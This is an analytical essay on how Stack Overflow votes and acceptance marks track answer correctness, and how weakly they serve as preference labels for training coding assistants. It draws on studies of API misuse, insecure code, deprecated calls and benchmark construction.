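In January 2021 Stack Overflow announced a project to find outdated answers and encourage people to update them, in its quarterly roadmap, *The Loop* (2021). By the April edition, the company had run a survey and was planning a temporary flag for users to mark outdated answers, so that it could measure how common they were. In the next edition, on 30 July, it said it had collected and analysed a set of flagged answers, but it gave no figure. It also announced a test of two ways to order the answers on a page, one purely by score and one with the accepted answer on top.

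By 8 September 2021, Stack Overflow had decided in favour of score. An official post on Meta Stack Exchange announced that the site would no longer pin the accepted answer to the top, a change users had been requesting since 2013. The post cited research showing that the company was "good to proceed" but gave no numbers. In the comments, one user took the experiment as proof that the asker is the person least qualified to choose the best answer, and another replied that it had not been designed to test that. The announcement reports no check of whether the answers that moved up were more correct or more current than the ones they replaced.

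The change can help only where another answer has a higher score than the accepted one. In Ellmann and Schnecke's data, this was true for fewer than one in five accepted answers to questions with at least one other answer. An outdated accepted answer that also has the highest score, as A does in the example above, stays on top.

One well-supported reply to the announcement asked the company to let acceptance break ties. This makes sense for the many questions whose answers all have 0 or 1 points, where the asker's test may be the only evidence. Other sites in the network could choose whether to keep the pin. On the list that users compiled, 28 sites wanted to remove it and 10 wanted to keep it, including Super User, a site for computer users, and Code Review, where programmers comment on each other's code. Votes from different sites, and Stack Overflow votes from before and after September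 2021, therefore come from pages that ordered answers differently.

The July roadmap also mentioned a "Trending" order, in which recent votes count for more than old ones. It gave no formula, but a simple version would multiply each vote by

½^(age of the vote in years)

so that votes from the current year count in full, last year's count half and those from the year before a quarter. In the example with answers A and B, A would still lead at the end of 2018 by about 36 to 14, and a year later by 24 to 21. At the end of 2020, B would lead by 24.5 to 18. It would have needed three years instead of 23.

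Giving more weight to recent votes can distort the ranking on pages with little voting, though. With this formula, one new vote counts as much as eight votes from three years earlier, so a single careless upvote could reorder the answers. Recent votes are also only a rough guide to whether the content is current. *Towards Recency Ranking in Community Question Answering* (2017), which proposes a way to rank Stack Overflow answers, defines freshness by how up to date an answer's content is, regardless of when the answer was posted. By that definition, a 2010 answer that somebody has kept up to date is fresher than one posted this morning with a deprecated function. The distinction matters because many answers drew complaints on their first day.

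Trending's effect also depends on how many people use it. In early 2022 Stack Overflow redesigned the menu for sorting answers, partly to make room for the new option. It disclosed in the announcement, *Revisiting changes to answer sorting menu*, that only about 0.25% of visitors clicked the existing sort buttons. The site remembers a user's choice, so the share of people who see a different order could be somewhat higher, but nearly everyone gets the default, which was "Highest score".

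The new sort order was available by April 2024. In *How to fix Stack Overflow*, lunarwatcher (2024), a user of the site, describes unpinning and Trending as the project's only two results and cites the project as an "uncontroversial example" of work that the company begins and then quietly drops. The author is openly unhappy with the company, but the list fits the official record. The flag for outdated answers was a research tool, and the version tags that had interested the staff are not on the list.

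Stack Overflow reported in March 2026 that its redesigned site was available in beta. The company's preview of the redesign listed no new rule for votes or acceptance, so answers are presumably still sorted by highest score by default, with a vote from 2008 counting as much as one from today.

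## How much information about correctness does a vote or acceptance label carry?

A label built from votes or acceptance carries very little information about API misuse or security. When exactly one of two Java answers misuses an API, the label favours the other about 56% of the time. When askers accepted one of a pair of answers, one secure and one insecure, they chose the secure one about 51% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in both cases.

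### How the marks become labels

A trainer can use votes and acceptance labels to select answers, training a model to imitate only those that were accepted or scored highly. This barely lowers the share of faulty answers. Keeping only the accepted or upvoted answers in Zhang's Java collection would discard roughly a third of the data and lower the share that ExampleCheck flags from 30.7% to 29%. In the Chen team's security sample, keeping only accepted answers would discard 893 of 1,429 answers and lower the insecure share from 45.1% to 44.6%.

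Votes and acceptance labels can also rank the answers to a question, so that two of them form a preference pair. An early example from the AI company Anthropic is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with negative votes scored −1. From each question they drew two answers with different scores, which produced 5.8 million training pairs.

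The "upvotes" in the formula are presumably net of downvotes, since the number could not otherwise be negative. An answer with 11 points (value 4) gets a higher value than one with 10 (value 3) but the same value as one with 21. Acceptance raises the value about as much as doubling the score does. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the code works. The votes didn't have to track whether code was correct for the team's purpose, though, because the team used these pairs only as a warm-up before training on much smaller datasets for other tasks.

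### The calculation for API misuse

Suppose a trainer draws one answer at random from the accepted or upvoted Java answers and another from the rest, and labels the first one better. The calculation assumes that the two draws are independent, so they are not competing answers to the same question. It also assumes that the tool's flags are correct, so that 29% of the accepted or upvoted answers and 34% of the rest are faulty.

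| Outcome | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rejected answer is faulty | 0.71 × 0.34 | 24.1% |
| Only the preferred answer is faulty | 0.29 × 0.66 | 19.1% |
| Exactly one answer is faulty | 0.2414 + 0.1914 | 43.3% |

In pairs with exactly one faulty answer, the label favours the sound answer 0.2414 ÷ 0.4328 ≈ 56% of the time, so label noise in these pairs is about 44%. About 43 of every 100 pairs are of this kind. The label is right in about 24 of them, and picking at random would be right in 21 or 22. In the other 57 pairs, both answers are faulty or neither is, so the label can't be right or wrong about misuse, but the model still learns to prefer one of the two.

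Information theory gives a stricter measure. A label that always identified the sound answer would carry one bit per pair, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A label that is right with probability *p* carries

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits, which is zero for a coin toss. At *p* = 0.558 this is about 0.01 bits.

False alarms don't change the result much. Zhang's team found that 72% of flags were correct overall. If that share holds in each group, about 21% of preferred answers and 24% of rejected answers are faulty, and the label is right in 55% of the pairs with one faulty answer. A reliable label would need a much wider gap. If 34% of rejected answers were faulty, only about 5% of preferred answers could be faulty for the label to be right nine times in ten.

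### The calculation for security

In the Chen sample, askers accepted 297 of the 785 secure answers (37.8%) and 239 of the 644 insecure ones (37.1%). Suppose we again draw one secure and one insecure answer independently from the whole pool. The chance that only the secure one was accepted is 0.378 × 0.629 ≈ 0.238, and the chance that only the insecure one was accepted is 0.371 × 0.622 ≈ 0.231.

Exactly one answer is therefore accepted in about 47% of pairs, and the accepted answer is the secure one in 0.238 ÷ 0.469 ≈ 51% of those. In a thousand such pairs, the label would be right about 508 times and a coin flip about 500 times. The label carries roughly 0.0002 bits per pair.

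The 95% interval from sampling error alone is about 45% to 56%, and near-copies in the sample make the true interval wider. Acceptance would be as informative about security as the marks are about API misuse at the upper end of this range, but would favour insecure code at the lower end. Labelling by score is no better in this sample, since secure answers outscored insecure ones about as often as the reverse.

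### When the two answers are rivals

Askell and colleagues drew both answers in each pair from the same question, as a trainer normally would. The 56% and 51% may not hold for such pairs, because those figures come from answers drawn from the whole pool and so also reflect differences between questions.

Acceptance depends partly on the question. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, questions that include code have an acceptance rate 8.4 percentage points higher than those that don't. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) compared questions from the same era, on the same main topic and from askers of similar reputation, and the difference fell to 5.0 points. Era, topic and reputation therefore accounted for about 40% of the original difference.

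Differences in question difficulty can make a label look informative when it isn't. In an invented example, 100 answers are to easy questions and 100 are to hard ones. Of the easy answers, 10 are faulty and readers upvote 80. Of the hard answers, 50 are faulty and readers upvote 40. Within each group, readers upvote faulty and sound answers at the same rate. Yet when the groups are combined, 23% of upvoted answers are faulty, compared with 40% of the others.

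Of the 120 upvoted answers, 28 (23%) are then faulty, 8 from the easy questions and 20 from the hard ones. Of the 80 answers without upvotes, 32 (40%) are faulty. When a pair contains one sound and one faulty answer, the label picks out the sound one 69% of the time if the pair is drawn from the whole pool, but only half the time if both answers are to the same question.

Askers' preferences could also lower the figure for same-question pairs. When a page offers both the code that accepts every certificate and a proper fix, the asker may well accept the first because it takes less work. The pooled sample mixes such pages with others that offered no such choice.

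The figure could also be higher. Voters can compare competing answers directly, and although flagged answers had more readers in the pooled data, that difference matters less when both answers are on the same page.

Answers to the same question can also share a fault, as all 22 answers to the question about file sizes did. Both answers in any pair from that page are faulty, so ranking them can't teach a model to avoid the bug. Neither Zhang's team nor Chen's compared answers to the same question, so we can't tell from their figures which of these effects is largest.

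### Random errors and systematic errors

A label that is wrong 44% of the time can still be useful if its errors are unrelated to anything in the answers. Given 300 pairs of one sound and one faulty answer, a label that is right 56% of the time has a roughly 98% chance of favouring the sound answer in most pairs. A label that is right 50.8% of the time needs about 16,000 pairs to have the same chance. Training sets can contain millions of pairs, so a model that could tell sound code from faulty code would learn to prefer sound code even from these weak labels.

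Systematic errors don't average out in this way. A preference model learns a score for each pair of answers, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) defines as

*s* = log (*P* ÷ (1 − *P*))

where *P* is the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second. More data brings the model's estimate of *P* closer to the preference in the labels. If people prefer the faulty answer in some recognisable situation, more data makes the model surer of that preference.

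The 51% for security could hide such a situation. Suppose it were the average of two equally common kinds of pair. In encryption pairs, the label favours the secure answer 62% of the time. In TLS pairs, it does so only 40% of the time, because the insecure code is simpler and clears the error message. A model can easily distinguish encryption code from TLS code, so it would learn to score secure encryption code above insecure code (*s* ≈ 0.49) and code that checks certificates properly below code that skips the check (*s* ≈ −0.41).

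A million more pairs would make both scores more precise, but the second would still be negative. A coding assistant trained to write whatever scores highest would then skip the certificate check nearly every time, even though 40% of the labels favoured the check. The overall noise rate is a poor guide to what a model will learn, because 49% noise could come from random error everywhere or from a consistent preference for bad code on one topic.

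Age can cause the same kind of error even if the trainer removes all dates, because code often shows roughly when it was written. If old answers have higher scores, a model could learn that old-fashioned code is better. Popularity has a similar effect when a trainer filters the whole site by raw score, because this favours answers on widely read topics.

Collecting more votes per answer doesn't solve this, because later voters who follow the accepted mark repeat any mistake the asker made.

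When Askell and colleagues pre-trained a model only to prefer the better text in each pair, it usually did worse on later tasks than a model without this step. Training the model to also predict the better text itself reversed the result. They hypothesize that a model trained only on preferences learns "trivial" features such as length and word frequency. The later tasks included judging summaries and choosing plausible endings for passages, so the experiment doesn't show what a model learns about faulty code.

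They also tested what happens when a model first learns the wrong order. They gave 676 two-letter symbols an arbitrary ranking, trained models on scrambled versions of it, and then trained them on the correct one. Mild scrambling did little harm, but beyond a certain point models did worse than if they had skipped the first stage, because they had to unlearn the wrong order. A ranking by votes is less arbitrary, but the experiment shows that training on many wrongly ordered pairs can be worse than not training on them at all.

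As a remedy, they dropped the fine ranking in the warm-up stage and taught the model only that one text in each pair was good and the other bad. Accuracy on later tasks averaged 5 points higher with 500 training pairs and 2 points higher with 5,000. This change makes it easier for the model to unlearn what it learned from the votes, but adds no information about which answer is correct.

### How predictable are the labels?

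If the marks were mostly random, nobody could predict them from an answer's text. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text predicts three Stack Overflow labels: acceptance, a high or low score, and the award of a bounty. A bounty is a sum of reputation points that the asker or another user offers on a question and awards to one answer. The study also covers 39 other tasks in fields from law to humour, because its main question is how much of people's taste a written rule can capture.

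The researchers tried to predict each label in three ways. The first used programs that compute features of the text. The second added a language model's ratings of every answer on written criteria. The third, the "full model", was a language model trained directly on the texts and their labels, in some versions together with the other ratings. All answers to a question were kept on the same side of the split between training and test data, so no model was tested on an answer after training on another answer to the same question. The results are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

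| Label | Answers | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the asker | 16,001 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Awarded a bounty | 23,498 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| High rather than low score | 12,202 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

For acceptance and bounties, the first column is based on a different selection of answers than the other two, which exaggerates its difference from them. On the same answers, the criteria added 0.08 for acceptance and 0.04 for bounties. Together, the written criteria and the programs capture about nine tenths of the full model's improvement over guessing.

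For acceptance, the programs and criteria reached 0.717 over all answers and 0.723 when the researchers compared only answers to the same question, so the predictability doesn't come from differences between questions. It doesn't seem to come from the habits of particular users either, because on bounties the full model's lead over the written criteria was 0.016 for people whose earlier choices were in its training data and 0.013 for people who weren't in that data. Many users evidently share the preferences behind these labels, and a model trained on the labels will learn them.

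Some of those preferences may well concern correctness. A model that reads the question can probably recognise an answer that misses the point, and askers have good reason to reject such answers. But faults of the kinds counted in the Java studies explain little of the pattern. Predicting whether an answer was accepted or upvoted only from whether ExampleCheck flagged it gives an AUC of 0.525, which is 0.5 plus half the five-point gap. Predicting acceptance only from whether an answer is secure gives 0.504. Both are far below the 0.73 to 0.81 that the full models reached, though they come from other sets of answers.

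Spangher and colleagues did not run any code from Stack Overflow. Their programs computed 940 features across all tasks, but only 17 tested whether something worked, and all 17 were for a task about code changes on GitHub. For Stack Overflow, the programs almost entirely measured surface features such as length and structure. The AUC of 0.74 for bounties therefore shows that these features predict fairly well who wins a bounty, but it doesn't show that the winning code was better.

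The closest thing to a test of correctness comes from Mathematics Stack Exchange, which has the same voting and acceptance system. Automated checks of the mathematics predicted acceptance barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance), while surface features reached 0.59. This is weak evidence about mathematical correctness, because many of the checks apply to only some of the answers and a program can't verify most written arguments.

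### The advantage of older answers

On the mathematics site, the same researchers compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question. The older answer had the higher score in 67.3% of pairs, and in 76.4% of pairs whose scores were at least five points apart. The longer answer had the higher score in only 52.9% of pairs.

Someone who knew only which of two mathematics answers came first would guess the vote label correctly about two times in three. For the pooled Java answers, knowing only which of the two was faulty would give a correct guess 56% of the time. On these figures, an answer's age predicts the label better than misuse does, though the two sites differ.

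The advantage of older answers may be fair, because experts may answer first and an old mathematical proof is as valid as a new one. On Stack Overflow, though, an older answer is more likely to describe software that has since changed, so a label that favours older answers is a bigger problem there.

Spangher and colleagues write that the age effect "applies identically" to Stack Overflow, but they report no measurement for that site. This is a reasonable guess because both sites run on the same software, though programming answers go out of date faster and newer ones may overtake them more often.

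On Stack Overflow, they tested whether timing explains the full model's lead over the written criteria in predicting votes. After they accounted for posting time and the order of the answers, the lead shrank from 0.034 to 0.018. They call the effect of timing negligible, and the interval they report for the comparison includes zero. The test does not show how much of the vote label itself reflects age, because the written criteria may also favour older answers.

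On the mathematics site, a stricter check removed everything that 36 suspect features, including an answer's position on the page, could explain. The full model's AUC fell from 0.644 to 0.579 for acceptance and from 0.654 to 0.578 for votes, so it lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing. The check also removes some real differences in quality, because a better answer may be longer or arrive sooner. The paper does not report this check for Stack Overflow, so the higher AUCs there may depend partly on the same features.

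## Do coding assistants reproduce the errors found on Stack Overflow?

Coding assistants make many of the errors that researchers have found on Stack Overflow, such as missing error handling, weak encryption and calls to outdated functions. The studies below don't show that the assistants learned these errors from Stack Overflow, and none of them tested whether training on votes or acceptance made the errors more common.

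### Three different claims

The complaint that AI repeats Stack Overflow's mistakes can mean three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that models make the same kinds of error, that they learned the errors from the site, or that using votes and acceptance as training labels made the errors worse.

To show that models make the same kinds of error, researchers can give a model questions from Stack Overflow and run the same check on its code and the human answers. Several studies have done something close to this, mostly with models that are now years old.

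To show that a model learned an error from Stack Overflow, researchers would have to train two models on the same data, except with the site's posts removed for one, and check whether that one makes the error less often. Finding the same error on the site and in a model's code is not enough. The flawed byte-count snippet, for example, was the most copied Java answer on Stack Overflow, so a model whose code prints "1000.0 kB" may have learned the bug from a copy on GitHub.

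To show that vote and acceptance labels made a model's code worse, researchers would have to train one model on Stack Overflow posts with the real labels and another on the same posts with the labels shuffled at random. The shuffled labels are needed because preference training can change how a model writes, for instance by making its answers longer, even if the labels carry no information. A third model without preference training would show how large that effect is. The researchers would then run the same correctness and security tests on code from all three.

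With about 1,400 test questions per model, such an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the error rate. Existing tests are nearly that large. The main expense is training, which the researchers would have to repeat several times because even two runs with identical labels produce slightly different models.

None of the studies here, including those from 2025 and 2026, trained a model with and without these labels and then measured correctness or security. The closest is the Anthropic team's experiment with a warm-up stage on votes, but its later tasks did not measure faults in code.

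### API misuse on questions that people had answered badly

For *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, a 2024 conference paper, Li Zhong and Zilong Wang collected 1,208 Stack Overflow questions about 18 Java methods from the ExampleCheck data. They included only questions whose posted answer misused an API. They gave a language model each question and the name of the method to use, and a program then checked the model's code against 41 usage rules from the ExampleCheck study.

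The table gives shares of all 1,208 answers. For the last column, the prompt also included an example that used the same method correctly.

| Model | Code compiles | Contains misuse | Contains misuse, with a correct example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 50% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 62% | 49% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 37% | 17% | 27% |
| Llama 2 | 9% | 1% | 47% |

Without an example to follow, Llama 2 mostly wrote no code, so its 1% is not a sign of careful coding. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 even counting only code that compiled (69% against 63%).

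GPT-4's 62% misuse rate can't be fairly compared with the 31% that Zhang's team found among Java answers on Stack Overflow, because Zhong and Wang kept only questions that a person had answered with a misuse. The human rate on their set is therefore 100% by design. GPT-4 wrote code that compiled and passed the check for 28% of these questions, but that doesn't show it does better than people. A fair test would take questions at random and check every answer, human and machine.

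Including a correct example in the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's misuse rate from 50% to 31%, but describing the usage rules in words did not lower it (52%). In one case that Zhong and Wang print, GPT-3.5 was asked to write text to a file and left out the exception handling until it saw the example. They present the new version as correct, but it no longer closes the file, so the text may stay in memory and never reach the disk.

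To explain the errors, they write that models learn from code repositories and will tend to misuse APIs if those repositories contain many misuses. They didn't examine any training data, and they suspect repositories, not Stack Overflow.

Coding assistants also make some kinds of error that studies of human code don't emphasise. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) hid method names or arguments in Python and Java code from GitHub, then asked StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GitHub Copilot (then running on GPT-4) to fill them in. They classified 6,701 mistakes by hand. Some were familiar from studies of human code, such as a missing call or argument. But the models also invented methods or arguments that don't exist, and chose real methods that did the wrong job.

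Code that calls an invented method usually fails the first time it runs, so an asker would probably not accept the answer. Accepted answers may therefore lack some of the errors that models are prone to but still contain others, such as missing exception handlers.

### Outdated calls in generated code

Library maintainers mark a function as deprecated when they advise against using it and plan to remove it. In 2021, for example, the machine-learning library PyTorch deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. For *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), Chong Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They searched public code for functions that used the old or the new call, cut each function off just before that call, and asked seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, to write the next line.

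Only 9% to 23% of the completions used either call. Of those, 25% to 38% used the deprecated one, depending on the model.

That range depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The models produced the old call 70% to 90% of the time when the surrounding code was outdated, but only 9% to 18% of the time when it was up to date. About a third of the prompts came from outdated code. If half had, CodeLlama's overall rate would have been about 47% instead of 34%.

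Wang and colleagues also suspect that the models learned deprecated calls from public repositories. They found 9,022 functions with deprecated calls in such repositories and 19,103 with the replacements, and they think the training data contained a similar mixture. They couldn't check this for CodeLlama or GPT-3.5, because the companies haven't published the data.

Labelling could not have helped in cases where a library changed after the models' training data ended. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek, on 270 such changes to Python libraries. They gave each model a short note about the change and asked for an example that used the new version. About 75% of the programs included an attempt to follow the note, and 43% of those ran. If the two averages can be multiplied, about 32%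 of all the programs did both.

Giving the models full documentation raised the share of programs that ran from 43% to 66%. Asking them to reason first or to review their own code added about 11 percentage points. Among the programs that did not reflect the update, 16% used the old call. Those models could not have learned the new call from Stack Overflow, regardless of votes, because nobody had written an answer about it yet.

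*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models of any of these studies. It has about 124,000 test items, built from 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In some items the model had to fill in a missing call in real code, and in others it had to name a function from its description or recall its parameters. The researchers compared functions that had stayed the same across versions with functions that had changed.

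GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the functions that had changed, and the gap was widest for the most recent library versions. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models scored higher overall but also lost accuracy on newer versions. Telling the models which version to write for made no measurable difference, but adding the documentation to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

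The models in this test couldn't look anything up, but many coding assistants now can. Cipollone and colleagues argue that the results still matter, because an assistant consults the documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated call that still runs doesn't prompt it to check.

Their errors also differed from those in the 2025 study. When the models were wrong, they rarely made up a function and usually chose a real one from the right library, but not the one required. The two tests differ too much to prove that newer models invent fewer functions. Neither repeats the check for missing exception handling or unclosed files, so it remains unclear how often recent models make the errors ExampleCheck looks for.

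### Security on the same questions

In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) picked 100 Stack Overflow posts about encryption in Java. Each post had an accepted answer, and the code in the question or that answer broke at least one security rule. They gave the questions word for word to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Its answers repeated almost every fault in the questions, and 97 of the 100 answers broke at least one rule.

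When the researchers asked for a "secure" solution, 42 answers had no faults. When they pointed to the faulty line in each of the others and asked whether it was safe, the model fixed 26 more. Of the 32 answers that were still faulty, 30 used an encryption mode called CBC, which hides patterns in a message but doesn't reveal whether the message has been altered. The researchers counted CBC as a fault everywhere, although they note that it is safe outside exchanges between a client and a server. A more lenient reviewer would have found far fewer problems in both the first and last rounds.

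The model could evidently produce safer versions of much of this code, but did so only when asked. People on Stack Overflow behaved similarly. In the wider sample of 400 posts, 209 posts with an accepted answer contained a fault, and only 17 accepted answers fixed the problem or warned about it. When an answerer repairs only what the asker complained about, other faults in the asker's code tend to remain.

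Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared Java answers on Stack Overflow with GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions. They took the Stack Overflow answers from the sample Chen's team had labelled and ran CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, on both sets. CodeQL needs code that compiles, so they ended up with only 108 pairs of snippets.

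| | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one vulnerability | 87 of 108 | 83 of 108 |
| Vulnerabilities in total | 248 | 302 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 158 | 183 |

ChatGPT's snippets had 18% fewer vulnerabilities in total than Stack Overflow's, but slightly more of them had at least one. The paper's conclusion swaps the two totals, apparently by mistake. The difference in totals is statistically significant only if each vulnerability is treated as an independent observation, which is doubtful when one snippet contains 24 of them. A comparison of the pairs found no significant difference (*p* = 0.25). On this evidence, the two sources were about equally insecure.

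Hamer and colleagues stress that only 25% of the 274 distinct vulnerabilities occurred in both ChatGPT's code and the Stack Overflow snippets. ChatGPT's code had 158 of them and the snippets had 183, so 67 were shared (158 + 183 − 274). This means 42% of ChatGPT's vulnerabilities also appeared in the matching Stack Overflow snippet, which is a lot of overlap, but more than half did not.

ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys into the code more often than Stack Overflow answers did (36 cases against 20), but used weak encryption or hashing less often (95 against 122). Faulty certificate checks, the weakness behind the code that trusts every server, were almost equally common (13 against 12).

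Hamer and colleagues ask why there would be any difference if the models were trained on Stack Overflow. They suggest that combining many sources may filter out some vulnerabilities, but they did not test this. All of these comparisons used GPT-3.5, so they can't show whether current assistants write safer code than the accepted answers.

### The accepted answer as the reference

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They labelled each answer sentence by sentence and counted it as incorrect if it contained any error. Many errors were conceptual, meaning the model had misunderstood what the asker wanted. Of the errors in code, 48% were faulty logic and 39% were misuse of a library or function.

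The researchers checked each ChatGPT answer against the accepted answer and also consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent with the accepted answer but only 52% were incorrect, so at least 26% were correct despite the inconsistency. If the researchers had relied on the accepted answer alone, they could have marked all of those wrong.

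Kabir and colleagues report a 52% error rate for ChatGPT's answers but don't report one for the human answers, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT was worse than people. When an accepted answer is used as the reference, its own faults are hard to detect, including the hidden kind that earlier studies found in many accepted answers.

Firouzi and Ghafari compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted answers only to judge whether the model had solved the problem, and rated 67 of the 100 about as good. They judged security separately, by fixed rules, which let them find that answers could solve the problem and still be insecure. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) relies more on acceptance and votes, treating accepted and most popular answers as the best that developers could provide. A model that scores well against that standard has matched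 what askers and voters chose, including any faults they missed.

Kabir's team also asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones, without telling them which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time. They said they liked its thoroughness and polished language. The group was small and mostly students, but the result fits the view that readers reward good explanations more reliably than they detect errors. A company that used these preferences as labels would have the same problem as one that used votes.

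### GitHub, tutorials and the question itself

Much of the faulty code on Stack Overflow also exists elsewhere. Most GitHub code that closes a `PrintWriter` leaves out the "finally" block too, so a model could learn that habit without training on Stack Overflow. Many Android apps contain the trust manager that accepts every certificate, and their developers may have found it on other sites. Tutorials also leave out error handling to keep examples short. Removing Stack Overflow from the training data might therefore change little, but this would have to be tested.

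Kabir's team found that ChatGPT was correct more often on popular questions than on rarely viewed ones (55% against 42%), and on questions posted before its release than on later ones (53% against 42%). They take this as a sign that it does better on topics its training data covers more. Some of that data probably came from Stack Overflow, and if so, it helped the model on balance. But manuals and blogs also cover popular topics well, so these results don't show which source helped.

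Whether the errors appear depends a good deal on the prompt. Adding the word "secure" removed the errors from 39 more encryption answers, and outdated code around the gap to be filled made an outdated completion far more likely. Matching the outdated code was arguably correct, since a project that uses an old version of a library may need the old call. However, a prompt can only bring out what the model has already learned. It doesn't explain where the model learned it, or why the default is the less secure version.

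The overlap that Hamer and colleagues found doesn't show whether ChatGPT copied from Stack Overflow either. If a question contains code with a hard-coded key, ChatGPT and a person may both keep the key without either having seen the other's answer. A useful control would be to count how many vulnerabilities two people's independent answers to the same question share. If they also shared about 42%, the overlap between ChatGPT and Stack Overflow would not be evidence of copying. If they shared much less, copying would be more plausible, though the model could still have copied from GitHub.

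The strongest evidence for blaming the labels is that a model can write the safe version and still produce the unsafe one, as GPT-3.5 did with encryption. Preference training affects which version a model produces, and askers often accepted code that removed a certificate error without making the connection safe. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether votes or acceptance were used to train GPT-3.5, and a model that continued the asker's own code would behave the same way. Certificate errors would suit the experiment with real and shuffled labels, because the insecure fix is short, popular and easy for a program to detect.

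## How can votes and acceptance be checked before they are used to train or test a coding assistant?

Running an answer's code against tests is the most dependable way to check whether it works, but this takes expert time and finds few security faults. Checks for security and age are practical for millions of answers, but they miss more.

### Running the code

For *DS-1000* (2022), Lai, Li and colleagues turned 451 Stack Overflow questions about Python data-science libraries into 1,000 test problems for coding models. To be chosen, a question needed at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. For two of the seven libraries, they also set a different minimum number of votes for each year, because older questions have had longer to collect them. Questions about Pandas needed 50 votes if asked in 2011 but only one if asked in 2021.

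The team took reference solutions from several high-scored answers but had to edit them all so that they would run. It also fixed the errors it noticed but did not report how many. It turned the examples in each question into tests and wrote more by hand. At least three people reviewed each problem.

In one case, an asker wanted the names of all columns in a table that contain the word "spike" but are not exactly "spike". The top-scored answer, with 367 points, was:

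```python
[col for col in df.columns if 'spike' in col]
```

The code also returns a column named exactly "spike". None of the asker's examples, such as "spike-2", had that name, so anyone who tried the code on them would have got the right result. Many voters had probably searched for a way to find columns that contain a word, and for them the answer was correct. Lai and colleagues added the missing condition and a stricter test.

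*DS-1000* reports a check of its tests on 2,800 programs that Codex, an OpenAI coding model of the time, had written for 70 of its problems. Reading the programs by hand showed that 1.8% of those that passed were wrong and 0.5% of those that failed were right. Wrong programs passed on four of the 70 problems. *DSCodeBench* (2025), a rival benchmark, describes the DS-1000 problems as loosely defined and their test inputs as too uniform. DS-1000 has an average of 1.6 test cases per problem, so a rare error like the one in the byte-count snippet would probably go undetected. Code that trusts every certificate would pass any test that only checks whether the connection works.

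Five people spent about 1,200 hours on the 1,000 problems. At that rate, 100,000 training answers would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work. Language models can write tests in much less human time, but they must work out the expected results from the question. If a model gets them by running the answer being tested, even a wrong answer will pass.

A model may also have seen the answers in training. Lai and colleagues gave Codex 20 exercises from a set that thousands of people had copied on GitHub, and 72.5% of its attempts were correct. When they changed what the exercises asked for without making them harder, for example from a maximum to a minimum, its accuracy fell to 23.6%. In 36% of cases, Codex still gave the answer to the original exercise. The team therefore altered more than half of the DS-1000 problems.

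### Searching for insecure code

Static analysis means examining code without running it. A security rule can be a simple list of what counts as insecure. For encryption with one shared key, Chen and colleagues listed DES, 3DES, RC2, RC4, Blowfish, and AES in ECB mode. Once somebody has written such rules, a program can apply them to every answer with almost no extra effort, as ExampleCheck does for API misuse.

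Simple rules can easily miss insecure code. In Java, `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` normally defaults to ECB mode, so a search for "ECB" misses it. Rules can also flag harmless code. Java's ordinary random-number generator is unsafe for creating passwords but fine for shuffling a playlist. More thorough tools often need code that compiles, which excludes most snippets.

In the Chen sample, 785 answers broke no security rule, and 297 of those were accepted. A trainer who also required acceptance would discard the other 488, or 62% of the secure answers, without making the rest any safer under these rules. Some of the 488 may not have solved the asker's problem, though, and security rules can't detect that.

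### Dates and library versions

Dropping old answers takes almost no effort, but age is a poor guide to security. In the Chen sample, secure answers were only slightly newer than insecure ones (delta = 0.07), so in a random pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the newer one is secure about 53% of the time. A date filter also discards old answers that still work and keeps new ones that were already obsolete when posted.

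Running the code with a stated version of each library is more precise. Lai and colleagues fixed the versions because some code works only in certain ones, such as code that uses `tf.math.reciprocal`, which exists only in newer versions of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. But they chose the newest versions that worked with Python 3.7, so DS-1000 now tests whether a model can write code for software that is several years old. A test set like this needs regular updates. Running the code also misses deprecated functions that still work, unless the tester records the warnings that many libraries print.

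### Scores adjusted for age

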